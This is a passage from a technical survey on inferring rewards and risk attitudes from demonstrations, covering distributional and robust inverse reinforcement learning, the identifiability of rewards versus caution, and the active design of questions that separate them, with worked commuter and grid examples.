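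The algorithm repeats three updates. First, it estimates the distribution of returns under the learner's policy. Then it adjusts the policy to score better on a risk measure, with a bonus for varied actions. Finally, it adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the penalty without straying far from a prior guess. It needs only recorded demonstrations, not transition probabilities, but the user must choose the prior, a family of reward distributions and the risk measure. The main experiments use CVaR at 0.05. Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where the reward updates stop making progress, but this doesn't guarantee that the reward is correct, and they don't claim to recover a unique true reward.

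In a test on a small grid, two squares had high rewards, one of which was random with a mean and variance of 1. A risk-averse agent went to the more reliable square in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both squares and detected the higher variance at the random one, while a Bayesian method that matches only averages missed it. However, to an agent that uses CVaR at 0.05, a normally distributed reward with that mean and variance is worth the same as a certain reward of about −1.06. An observer who assumed the agent was risk-neutral could therefore have explained why it avoided the random square by inferring a low fixed reward there. The inferred variance is only as reliable as the observer's assumption about the agent's attitude to risk.

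Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 159 recordings of mice moving freely with no explicit reward. Earlier research had suggested that dopamine acts as a reward signal in this setting. The average rewards that the method inferred from behaviour correlated with average dopamine levels at about 0.3, and their distributions were closer to the dopamine measurements than those from the Bayesian method. The correlation is modest, but the method had no access to the dopamine data.

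Its strongest results came from three simulated robots that risked rare, heavy penalties for moving too fast or tilting too far. After ten demonstrations, the learned policies earned 98% to 103% of the demonstrators' rewards, compared with 39% to 89% for behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions. The demonstrators had learned to maximise CVaR, and the method used the same kind of risk measure. Wu and colleagues report that other measures also work if they are not too far from the demonstrator's real attitude to risk. They leave learning the measure itself to future work.

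### Copying the distribution of returns

An imitator may not need to know why the demonstrator takes the risks it does. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, look for a policy that produces the same distribution of returns as the demonstrator's. They measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative probability curves:

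$$W=\int\big|F_\pi(z)-F_E(z)\big|\,dz.$$

In the wallet example, this distance is 75. The dominance penalty is smaller because it counts only the part of the area where the demonstrator does worse than the learner.

If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the two average returns differ by at most $\epsilon$ and their CVaRs by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. For any utility whose slope is at most $L$, the average utilities differ by at most $L\epsilon$. An imitator that matches the distribution closely will therefore do nearly as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without knowing that standard. This avoids the mistake of the imitator that takes the long shot. But if the odds change, the old distribution may be impossible to achieve, and the method can't predict what the demonstrator would do instead.

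The main version of the method assumes that the observer knows the reward. As in utility learning, Markovian policies are not enough, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy based on the state, the step and the reward collected so far can match the demonstrator's return distribution exactly, even if the demonstrator also reacts to other parts of its history. To build this policy, they average the demonstrator's action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same state with the same total reward.

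Their first algorithm, RS-BC, estimates these averages by counting. For each state, step and rounded total, it records how often the demonstrator took each action and copies those frequencies. Their second, RS-KT, requires known transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of returns and solves a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. RS-KT needs on the order of $(H^2/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states and actions. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success for RS-BC grows with the number of states and actions and with $H^6/\epsilon^3$.

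The table shows the average distance from the demonstrator's return distribution in 50 random problems with two states, two actions and five steps. MIMIC-MD is an existing imitation method that, like behaviour cloning, uses Markovian policies.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
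| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The two Markovian methods stop improving with more data because they do not use the running total. When the demonstrator did not use the running total either, behaviour cloning was the most accurate method, since it had less to estimate.

RS-KT's advantage should appear in larger problems. With 300 states, RS-BC's distance was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. Running all of RS-KT would have been slow, so Lazzati and Metelli tested only its first step, which estimates the return distribution. The estimate was within 0.008 of the true distribution on average, so the final policy's error would be at most about twice that, apart from rounding.

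If the reward is unknown, the imitator has to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, when the transition probabilities are known, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the number of states times the number of actions times $H^3/\epsilon^2$. They assume a procedure that can find the matching policy, but they don't yet have a practical one.

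## Recovering rewards from an agent that plans for the worst dynamics

The demonstrators in the last section knew the probabilities they faced. A robust agent instead plans for the worst probabilities in its uncertainty set, and an observer who treats it as risk-neutral will wrongly attribute its precautions to its reward function.

*Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Mai and Jaillet, 2021) shows how to recover the reward of an agent that plans for the worst dynamics. Mai and Jaillet write that, as far as they know, existing IRL methods all assume that the expert knows the dynamics with certainty. This is a fair description of most of the field, but it leaves out the risk envelopes of Singh and colleagues, which can represent uncertainty about the probabilities.

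### A softmax agent that distrusts its model

Mai and Jaillet's agent values each action at its reward plus the worst discounted continuation in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V(s').$$

$V$ is the smoothed maximum of the action values, as before, and the agent chooses by the usual softmax rule. The minimum is the only change from the soft Bellman equation.

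Mai and Jaillet prove that this behaviour maximises the agent's worst-case return plus its entropy bonus, as long as each state and action has its own set of possible transition probabilities. The worst probabilities for an action then don't depend on how often the agent takes it, so the agent can work them out before choosing how to act. If the probabilities for different actions in a state depend on each other, the worst case also depends on how often the agent takes each action. The agent still follows a softmax rule, but the worst probabilities are harder to calculate. For sets with no such structure, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

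In the experiments, the set contains every distribution $q$ whose relative entropy from the true probabilities is at most $\epsilon$. The worst of these distributions shifts probability towards low-value states, much as the entropic agent's tilted distribution shifts it towards high costs. Finding it only requires a search for the strength of the tilt.

To infer the reward, the observer starts with a guess, solves the equations above, and calculates how probable the demonstrated actions would be. It then changes the reward to make those actions more probable. This is maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method, with the robust equations in place of the ordinary ones. The extra minimisation multiplies the computing time by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

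### Tests with a known uncertainty set

Mai and Jaillet tested the method on two simulated tasks. In Objectworld, the agent can stay put or move in four directions on a grid with coloured objects scattered at random. In the highway task, the agent drives on a three-lane road among cars and motorcycles, some of them police, and can change lanes or go up to four times as fast as the traffic. Each demonstration lasted eight steps. Some demonstrators followed the softmax rule and others always took the best action.

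The size of the set, $\epsilon$, ranged from 0 to 0.1. At 0, the demonstrator has no doubt about the dynamics. At 0.1, it plans as if a bad event with a true chance of 10% had a chance of about 26%, and one with a true chance of 50% had a chance of about 72%.

The researchers compared their robust method with standard maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator plans with fixed transition probabilities. They measured how much true reward a policy based on the inferred reward lost, both in the original environment and in new random ones. The robust method lost less in every test, especially in Objectworld, and its advantage grew with $\epsilon$.

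These tests favour the robust method because Mai and Jaillet give the observer the uncertainty set, which specifies exactly how far the demonstrator's doubts extend. The observer also knows the true odds, which the demonstrator does not, so only the reward is left to infer. Nobody has this information about a human driver. The tests also don't show what happens when the observer's $\epsilon$ is wrong, except in the extreme case of the standard method, which in effect sets it to zero.

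### A reward that imitates robustness

An observer who ignores robustness can explain a robust agent's behaviour perfectly and still get its reward wrong. Let $p$ be the nominal transition probabilities and $V$ the robust agent's value function. Define a new reward by adding $\gamma$ times the difference between the worst and the nominal expected continuation value:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Big[\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}E_q[V(s')]-E_p[V(s')]\Big].$$

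An ordinary softmax agent can be given the reward $\tilde r$ and plan with $p$. If its value function is also $V$, it values an action at $\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma E_p[V(s')]$. The two nominal terms cancel, which leaves $r(s,a)$ plus the worst discounted continuation, and this is the robust agent's $Q(s,a)$. These action values give back the same $V$, so $V$ solves the ordinary agent's soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the agent's value function, and both agents have the same choice probabilities in every state. The same argument works for agents who always take the best action.

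As long as the set contains the nominal probabilities, the adjustment is never positive. It acts as a penalty on each action, and is larger when the agent has more to lose from being wrong about the probabilities.

Suppose an action leads either to a good state worth 10 or to a bad state worth 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The nominal probability of the bad state is 0.1, and the highest probability in the set is 0.2. The expected continuation value is 9 under the nominal probability and 8 under the worst case, so the adjustment is $0.9\times(8-9)=-0.9$. An agent that plans with the nominal probability but whose reward for the action is 0.9 lower would behave the same way.

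If the value of the bad state falls to −10, the two expected values become 8 and 6, and the adjustment needed is −1.8, but the reward inferred earlier still includes an adjustment of −0.9. In the table, the action has no immediate reward, and the last column gives the value an observer would predict from the reward inferred in the first case.

| Value of the bad state | Nominal expected value | Worst expected value | Adjustment needed | Action's value to the robust agent | Predicted value |
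| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 8 | −0.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| −10 | 8 | 6 | −1.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

Suppose the agent also has a safe action worth 6, and $\lambda$ is 1. In the first case, the agent takes the risky action 77% of the time, and the observer's model fits this exactly. In the second, the agent takes it only 35% of the time, but the observer predicts 57%. In the third, the "bad" state is as good as the other, so the risky action carries no risk, but the observer still predicts some reluctance to take it. The inferred reward therefore fails to transfer, overpredicting the risky action in the second case and underpredicting it in the third.

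This probably explains part of the standard method's losses in new environments. The adjusted reward can also mislead a helper in the original environment. If the helper knows the true odds and maximises $\tilde r$, it will repeat the demonstrator's precautions, including any that are unnecessary under the true odds.

### Inferring the uncertainty set as well

When the observer knows the set, the reward is no more ambiguous than for an ordinary softmax agent. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $v$ the robust agent's value function and produces the observed policy:

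$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\min_{q\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}E_q[v(s')].$$

This is the formula of Cao and colleagues with the worst-case expectation in place of the nominal one. It works for every uncertainty set, so an observer who doesn't know the set can assume one of any size, from zero up to a set containing every possible distribution, and find a reward that fits perfectly. More data from the same environment won't help, because all these explanations give the observed actions the same probability. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, giving each state and action its own $\epsilon$ would add 40 unknowns to the reward's 40, while the policy would still supply only 30 facts.

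An observer who knows the reward can sometimes infer $\epsilon$ from a little data. In the first case in the table, an agent who chooses the risky action 77% of the time must value it at 7.2, so it is planning for a 20% chance of the bad state, which corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.044. If the observer wrongly believes that the action brings an immediate reward of 0.9, they will conclude from the same choices that the agent is planning for a 30% chance, which more than triples $\epsilon$ to 0.154. An error of 0.9 in the other direction makes the agent appear to have no doubts about the dynamics.

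The agent's beliefs could also explain its behaviour. Mai and Jaillet prove that the agent's worst-case value is the same whether the agent or the opponent commits first. The robust agent therefore behaves like an ordinary softmax agent who is certain that the worst-case dynamics are the true ones.

Reward shaping can also change how a robust agent behaves. Shaping with the nominal probabilities does not change a risk-neutral agent's choices, but it can change the gap in value between good and bad states, and a robust agent's caution depends on that gap. In the example, suppose a designer subtracts 10 from the value of the good state and adds 8.1 to the action's immediate reward to compensate. A risk-neutral agent values the action at 8.1 before and after, but the robust agent's value rises from 7.2 to 8.1 because both states are now worth the same. Shaping an inferred reward to speed up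 training may therefore remove precautions that the original reward would have produced.

### When it is the learner that is cautious

Several methods with similar names make the learner robust without assuming that the demonstrator was robust. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner whose environment works differently from the demonstrator's, such as a self-driving car that learns from recordings of another model of car. The demonstrator behaves optimally in its own environment. The learner sees how often the demonstrator visited each state and tries to match those frequencies.

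Viano and colleagues prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $d$ is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, summed over next states. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Moving a single percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes $d$ equal to 0.02, so the learner could lose up to 1.8 in an environment where no policy can earn more than 10. To limit such losses, their learner trains against the worst dynamics within some distance of its own.

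Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. The reward adjustment that imitates robustness depends on the action, so a reward that depends only on the state usually can't reproduce it everywhere. This restriction could help an observer detect robustness, but only if the true reward has that form. A driver who dislikes braking hard, for example, has a reward that also depends on the action.

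Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the demonstrator's reward together with its beliefs about the dynamics. Their demonstrator fully trusts a single model of the environment, which may be wrong. They warn that without further assumptions an observer cannot distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. Their breakdown of the likelihood of the demonstrations includes a term equal to $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected continuation value under the estimated beliefs and under the true dynamics. This term has the same form as the reward adjustment, with the estimated beliefs in place of the worst-case dynamics.

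To limit the ambiguity, the method uses a prior that favours accurate beliefs. It was tested on a five-by-five grid where the demonstrator walks to the far corner. With a very weak prior, the method inferred that the demonstrator believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the rules forbid, and gave the true goal only a 21% probability of being the target. With stronger priors, the illegal moves became rarer and the probability rose above 40%.

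The "robust" in their title describes the learner. When the prior is strong, the estimated model must be accurate where there are data, and elsewhere the method trains the learner against the worst dynamics. Their algorithms beat the competing methods in six of nine tests on simulated robots. This is a good result for imitation, but it isn't evidence that the demonstrators were robust.

A learner can also be cautious about the reward. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) start from a probability distribution over the rewards that might explain the demonstrations. Their learner maximises a weighted average of its expected return and its CVaR across those rewards. The user sets the weight to suit the task, because a car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually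 carry on. Brown and colleagues do not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so the learner can be safer than the person it learned from.

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) considers only the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations. In its example, the learner picks a route worth at least 90 over one that might be worth only 70.

The term "uncertainty set" can refer to the observer's uncertainty rather than the agent's. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer missing parts of an MDP along with the reward. In one of their examples, the observer knows that one square of a grid is blocked but not which one, and has to work it out from the agent's behaviour. The set contains the squares the observer thinks could be blocked, and the agent isn't guarding against anything.

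### Estimating how much an agent distrusts its model

Economists have studied most directly whether data can reveal an agent's distrust of its own model. Christensen (2018), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, considers a decision maker who has Hansen and Sargent's constraint or multiplier preferences and so fears that a benchmark model is wrong. With multiplier preferences, the worst-case probabilities are

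$$q(s')\;\propto\;p(s')\,\exp\big(-V(s')/\theta\big).$$

Here $\theta$ sets the penalty for departing from the benchmark $p$, so a larger $\theta$ makes the agent less cautious, the opposite of its effect on the entropic agent.

Suppose again that the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 0, and that the decision maker acts as if the bad state had a probability of 20%. At least three descriptions fit:

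- The benchmark probability is 10% and $\theta$ is 12.3.
- The benchmark probability is 3.3% and $\theta$ is 5.
- The benchmark probability is 20% and the decision maker has no fear of being wrong.

Christensen proves that, in general, for every $\theta$ there is a benchmark that leads to the same worst-case model. The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the utility function, the discount factor and the worst-case model.

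If the observer knows the benchmark and the utility function, $\theta$ and the discount factor are easier to recover. Christensen gives conditions under which no nearby combination of the two fits the data equally well, though a distant one might. The data must include something that responds to the decision maker's view of the future, such as returns on assets. In practice, researchers usually estimate the benchmark from historical data and assume the decision maker starts from it too. This is a milder version of rational expectations, in which people have the right model but don't trust it.

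Christensen applied the theory to consumption growth, using a benchmark that combines several forecasting models. The implied pessimism changed over time, and the worst-case model gave very low growth a much higher probability in bad times than in good times. A simpler linear benchmark would have missed this because it shifts the forecast by the same amount in every state of the economy.

The theory extends to a decision maker who learns about a hidden state, such as whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. This version has two parameters, one for distrust of the model and one for distrust of the decision maker's own beliefs about the hidden state. Christensen notes that similar arguments give conditions for identifying both, again when the benchmark is known.

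Fear of a wrong model is hard to separate from patience without price data, as with the savers earlier. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* credits this result to Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, who estimated their model in 1999 from US data on consumption and investment. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* uses the result to build a population whose members differ in both fear and patience but make identical choices about consumption and saving.

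### How much distrust would be reasonable

Because choices often don't reveal the parameter, Hansen, Sargent and others developed a way to set it by asking how much distrust the evidence could justify. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that people should fear models that would be hard to tell apart from their own with the data they have. The measure is the detection-error probability. A statistician sees a record of length $T$ and has to say whether the benchmark or the worst-case model produced it. The detection-error probability is the average of the chances of a mistake in the two cases:

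$$\tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks worst case}\mid\text{benchmark})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{picks benchmark}\mid\text{worst case}).$$

It is 50% when the models are identical and approaches zero when the record clearly separates them.

Suppose the commuter's benchmark model has a jam on 10% of days and the worst-case model has one on 20%. The statistician picks whichever model makes the observed number of jams more likely. The detection-error probability is about 26% after 20 days, 16% after 50 and 8% after 100. A newcomer therefore has good reason to plan for a 20% chance of a jam, but someone with years of experience does not.

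Researchers can choose a minimum detection-error probability and work back to the strongest preference for robustness it allows. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, used this probability to constrain the one parameter that governs their agent's preference for robustness. *Robust portfolio optimization with multi-factor stochastic volatility* (2019) applies it to an investor with four such parameters and confirms that the probability falls as any of them rises. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) adapts it for statisticians who want to allow for errors in their models.

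QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains how Barillas and colleagues used this method to reconsider asset prices that seemed to imply implausibly high risk aversion. They found that modest doubts about the model, which are easier to believe, could explain the prices instead. The difference matters for policy, because a steadier economy would help investors who dislike fluctuations they understand well, but better information might help more if they doubt the model.

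Detection-error probabilities do not use the agent's choices, however, so they show only what a sensible person could fear, and an observer who relies on them has to assume that the agent is sensible. If an analyst decides that the commuter can't reasonably plan for more than a 15% chance of the bad state, but the commuter is planning for 20%, the inferred reward will be wrong. In the example with states worth 10 and 0, the reward for the action will be 0.45 too low, because it absorbs half of the adjustment of −0.9. The measure is probably more useful as a check. If an uncertainty set fitted to someone's behaviour includes odds that their experience has clearly ruled out, the observer may have misread a preference as fear of a bad outcome.

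Planning with a given uncertainty set is well developed. For example, *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) uses a robust MDP to plan investments when the transition probabilities are only estimates. Methods that infer the set from behaviour, such as the one Li, Liang and colleagues use for grid operators, need much more prior knowledge, for example of the agent's costs, data or benchmark model. An observer who knows none of these has to watch the agent in situations where a preference would lead to different choices than a fear of bad dynamics would.

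## Choosing observations that tell reward and attitude apart

Most of the observers discussed so far could only use the behaviour they happened to see. But a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, an automated investment adviser can choose its questions, and a self-driving car can brake to see how the driver behind reacts. Each can create situations in which a difference in reward would lead to different choices from a difference in attitude to uncertainty.

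### Certain outcomes first

Choices between guaranteed outcomes are a sensible place to start, because an agent ranks such outcomes by reward whatever its attitude to risk.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) starts with an agent that never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state. The observer can set the transition probabilities freely. To compare two states, the observer lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. A single environment can pair off all the states, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 1,000 states, ten environments are enough to find the best state and ten more to find the worst.

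A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another, but choices between outcomes with different delays can. In a maze that Amin and Singh describe, the agent prefers square $x$ to square $y$ but goes to $y$ if $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.8, other squares are worth nothing and $y$ is 4 steps away. Since the agent chooses $y$ when $x$ is 11 steps away, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, as much as $x$. If it still chooses $x$ when $x$ is 10 steps away, $y$ is worth at most $0.8^6$, or 26%, as much. This comparison doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk, but the observer has to know the discount factor.

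Tung and colleagues note that robot trainers usually show people fixed trajectories and ask which they prefer. The answers can reveal a reward, but not how the person feels about a small chance of a collision.

### Gambles with known odds

Amin and Singh set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, then use gambles to find the rewards of the remaining states. In each of these states, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $q$ and to the best state otherwise. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent when the state's reward is $1-q$. In each environment, the observer adjusts $q$ for all the states at once and halves the range of possible rewards for each, so seven environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The whole procedure takes fewer than 30 environments for 1,000 states. It recovers the reward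 up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects this agent's behaviour.

This step fails if the observer doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent applies CVaR at 0.5 and a state is worth 0.5. The agent is indifferent when $q$ is 0.25, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes then averages 0.5. An observer who assumes the agent is risk-neutral concludes that the state is worth 0.75. Similarly, a state worth 0.8 appears to be worth 0.9.

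These errors lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the agent can have the 0.8 state for certain or take a gamble with a 25% chance of the middle state, worth 0.5, and a 75% chance of the best state. The agent values the gamble at 0.75, so it takes the certain state. The observer values the gamble at 0.94 and the certain state at 0.9, so it predicts that the agent will gamble. If the observer had measured the middle state with delays, it would have found the correct value of 0.5, and the gap between that and its estimate of 0.75 would have shown the agent's attitude to risk.

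Prospect theory makes the gambles harder to interpret, because a person may distort both the outcomes and the probabilities. The economist Mohammed Abdellaoui's two-step method deals with the outcomes first. Suppose a person is indifferent between a coin toss for €100 or €20 and one for €130 or €10. With $w$ as the weight of the better outcome, this means that

$$w\,[v(130)-v(100)]=(1-w)\,[v(20)-v(10)].$$

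If the person is also indifferent between a toss for €130 or €20 and one for €165 or €10, the right-hand side is the same, so going from €130 to €165 adds as much value as going from €100 to €130. The observer learns this without knowing $w$. After measuring enough of the value curve, the observer can vary the probabilities to find the weights.

Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, estimate both curves together and use each answer to design the next question. This is difficult because values and weights multiply each other, as costs and probabilities did in the half-space method. The method uses four types of question that produce linear constraints. So far they have tested it only on simulated answers.

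### Bets on an event and its opposite

An observer can also use known odds to measure an agent's attitude to unknown ones. The observer asks which known chance of winning €10 the agent finds as good as a bet that pays €10 if the next ball from Ellsberg's unknown urn is red, and then asks the same about black. The cautious person who allows for 40 to 60 red balls answers 40% both times. These answers add up to 80%, and the 20-point shortfall from 100% is the width of the person's range. Someone convinced that the urn holds 60 red balls answers 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%.

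The prize is the same in every bet, so its value to the person cancels out. Attitudes to known risks mostly cancel out too. However, an agent who applies CVaR at 0.2 assigns zero value to any bet with less than an 80% chance of winning, so the observer needs bets that this agent will probably win. The test also misses someone who distrusts all odds equally, because their answers will add up to 100%.

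### New transition probabilities

In tasks with many steps, the observer also has to separate what an action earns immediately from what it leads to. For a softmax agent, one environment leaves one free number per state. If the observer sees the same reward at work in two environments, the two formulas for that reward must agree:

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1 E_{p_1}[v_1(s')]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2 E_{p_2}[v_2(s')]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

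The observer has one such equation for each state-action pair, so 10 states and 4 actions give 40 equations for the 20 unknown values in $v_1$ and $v_2$. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that the observer can run in advance to check whether two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. With $n$ states, the matrix of coefficients in the equations must have rank $2n-1$. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification can fail when a shaping term in one environment changes the reward in exactly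 the same way as a different shaping term in the other.

The environments don't have to be very different. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from behaviour in two environments, one where 40% of moves went to a random neighbouring square and one where 20% did. They also recovered it from two agents with different discount factors in the same environment. But the observer must know the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the noise level. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can make the matrix appear to pass the test when it doesn't, so they also derive a safety margin.

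Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else and of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A commuter may enjoy sunny days, but the choice of road doesn't affect the weather, so an observer can't infer this enjoyment from a risk-neutral commuter's choices. If jams were more common on rainy days, the enjoyment might affect a risk-sensitive commuter's choice of road, because jams and rain would then tend to occur together.

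Predicting behaviour in a new environment does not require finding the whole reward. Existing observations are enough if watching an agent there would rule out no further rewards. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy grid, where the reward was never fully identifiable. After observing agents under four different wind patterns, they could compute the best policy for any other pattern. In a model of a company's investments, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the inferred reward still led to the right policy in a third environment. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they recovered it exactly.

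All these theorems assume a risk-neutral agent, apart from the softmax agent's bonus for varied actions. If the agent plans for the worst case, the expectations in the equation become minimums over unknown sets, and the equation is no longer linear. In the earlier example, the robust agent's risky action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the nominal chance of the bad state is 10%, the agent plans for 20% and values the action at 7.2. When the nominal chance is 30% and the uncertainty set is the same size, it plans for 44% and values the action at 5.0.

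An observer who assumes risk neutrality and doesn't know the values of the two states can fit both cases perfectly by concluding that the bad state is about 12 worse than the good one, when the true difference is 10, and that the action has an immediate reward of −0.7. The mistake shows at a third set of odds, but the difference is small. At a nominal chance of 50%, the agent values the action at 3.2 and the observer predicts 2.9. If there is also a safe action worth 6 and $\lambda$ is 1, the agent takes the risk 5.6% of the time, while the observer predicts 4.1%. Distinguishing these rates would take around a thousand choices.

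Two environments might still be enough if a single number describes the attitude, since that adds only one unknown and there are 20 spare equations. None of the theorems proves this. If the size of the uncertainty set can differ for each action in each state of each environment, there are 80 more unknowns, and two environments are not enough.

### Letting each answer choose the next question

Cheng and colleagues treat the cost function, the attitude to risk and, in multi-step tasks, the discount factor as unknown. They describe attitudes with spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. The observer starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. For each question, the observer designs an environment by setting the probability that each action leads to each state, and the agent shows what it would do there.

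Cheng and colleagues prove that any two candidates on the list would choose differently in some environment. The proof requires at least three states, each with a different cost. If only two costs were possible, every agent would pick the action that made the higher cost less likely, and an observer would learn nothing about its attitude. The proof also excludes agents who give unlimited weight to the worst outcomes. An observer who asks random questions will therefore eventually find the true candidate.

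To find it sooner, the observer calculates how much each candidate would regret the agent's choices, meaning how much worse that candidate would rate them than its own best actions. Each candidate's weight is proportional to

$$\exp(-k\times\text{total regret}),$$

where $k$ controls how quickly the observer makes up its mind. A good question is one where two candidates would each strongly regret the other's choice. The method multiplies these two regrets and looks for the environment with the largest product, either for the two leading candidates or on average over all pairs.

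In simulations with 36 candidates, the observer needed up to 5,000 rounds to identify the agent using random questions. Both ways of designing questions were much faster. Learning took longer in tasks with many steps, where the observer also had to find the discount factor. A larger $k$ speeds up learning but can make the observer settle on the wrong candidate.

In another test, the agent's true risk level, 0.24, was not among the observer's candidates, which were 21 evenly spaced levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The observer settled on a nearby candidate when given designed questions and never settled on one when given random questions. Cheng and colleagues count this in favour of designed questions. But 0.24 is exactly halfway between two candidates, 0.22 and 0.26, so indecision seems reasonable, and confidence in either one could mislead whoever uses the result.

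Reducing the number of questions can also make each one harder to answer. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the costs, a single question can pick out the right risk measure from any finite list. For 36 candidates, their construction requires a person to choose among 36 gambles over 73 possible outcomes, which few people could do reliably. Mistakes matter more when later questions depend on earlier answers, as *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) warns, citing Bertsimas and O'Hair. Cheng and colleagues' weights may reduce the effect of mistakes, since a candidate that loses weight after an unexpected answer can regain it.

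*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses active questioning to speed up the half-space method for risk envelopes. Many of that method's cuts remove only distributions that earlier cuts already removed. The direction of a cut depends on how costly each event would have been, which the observer can estimate in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore make an event more likely if they expect it to lead to a situation where the next cut has a new direction. In one example with three events, this gave the events probabilities of 51%, 31% and 17%.

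Chen and colleagues compared the active version with the original method on six random simulated systems, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each. The active version's prediction errors fell faster and varied less between runs. They show this in graphs but don't report how many observations it saved. In a driving simulator, they let the leading car choose its manoeuvres with fixed probabilities and checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the informative ones. It would have in the example they describe, but this doesn't show that the method would have learned faster from a person.

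Choosing events this way also causes a problem when a driver learns the odds from experience. If the leading car brakes more often to learn about the driver behind, that driver has good reason to expect more braking, and the envelope changes during the measurement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fixed envelope.

### Four questions for five commuters

Consider again the five commuters who all take the 40-minute back road to avoid a motorway that takes 30 minutes when clear and 90 when jammed. The true chance of a jam is one in ten. Four questions can tell them apart:

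1. Today the motorway will take exactly 37 minutes. Which road do you take?
2. Would you rather have €10 if the motorway is clear tomorrow, or an 85% chance of €10 in a lottery?
3. Would you rather have €10 if the motorway jams tomorrow, or a 12% chance of €10 in a lottery?
4. A source you trust announces that the chance of a jam has fallen to one in 20. Which road do you take?

| Commuter | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
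| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the back road, worth 5 minutes | Back road | Clear road | Lottery | Motorway |
| Thinks jams happen one day in five | Motorway | Lottery | Jam | Motorway |
| Plans for the worst between 1 in 20 and 1 in 5 | Motorway | Lottery | Lottery | Motorway |
| CVaR at 0.2 | Motorway | Clear road | Either | Back road |
| Minds squared time | Motorway | Clear road | Lottery | Motorway |

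The observer needs at most three answers. A commuter who chooses the back road in the first question must enjoy it, because there is no risk to avoid. If they choose the motorway, the second question shows whether they are pessimistic about the motorway staying clear.

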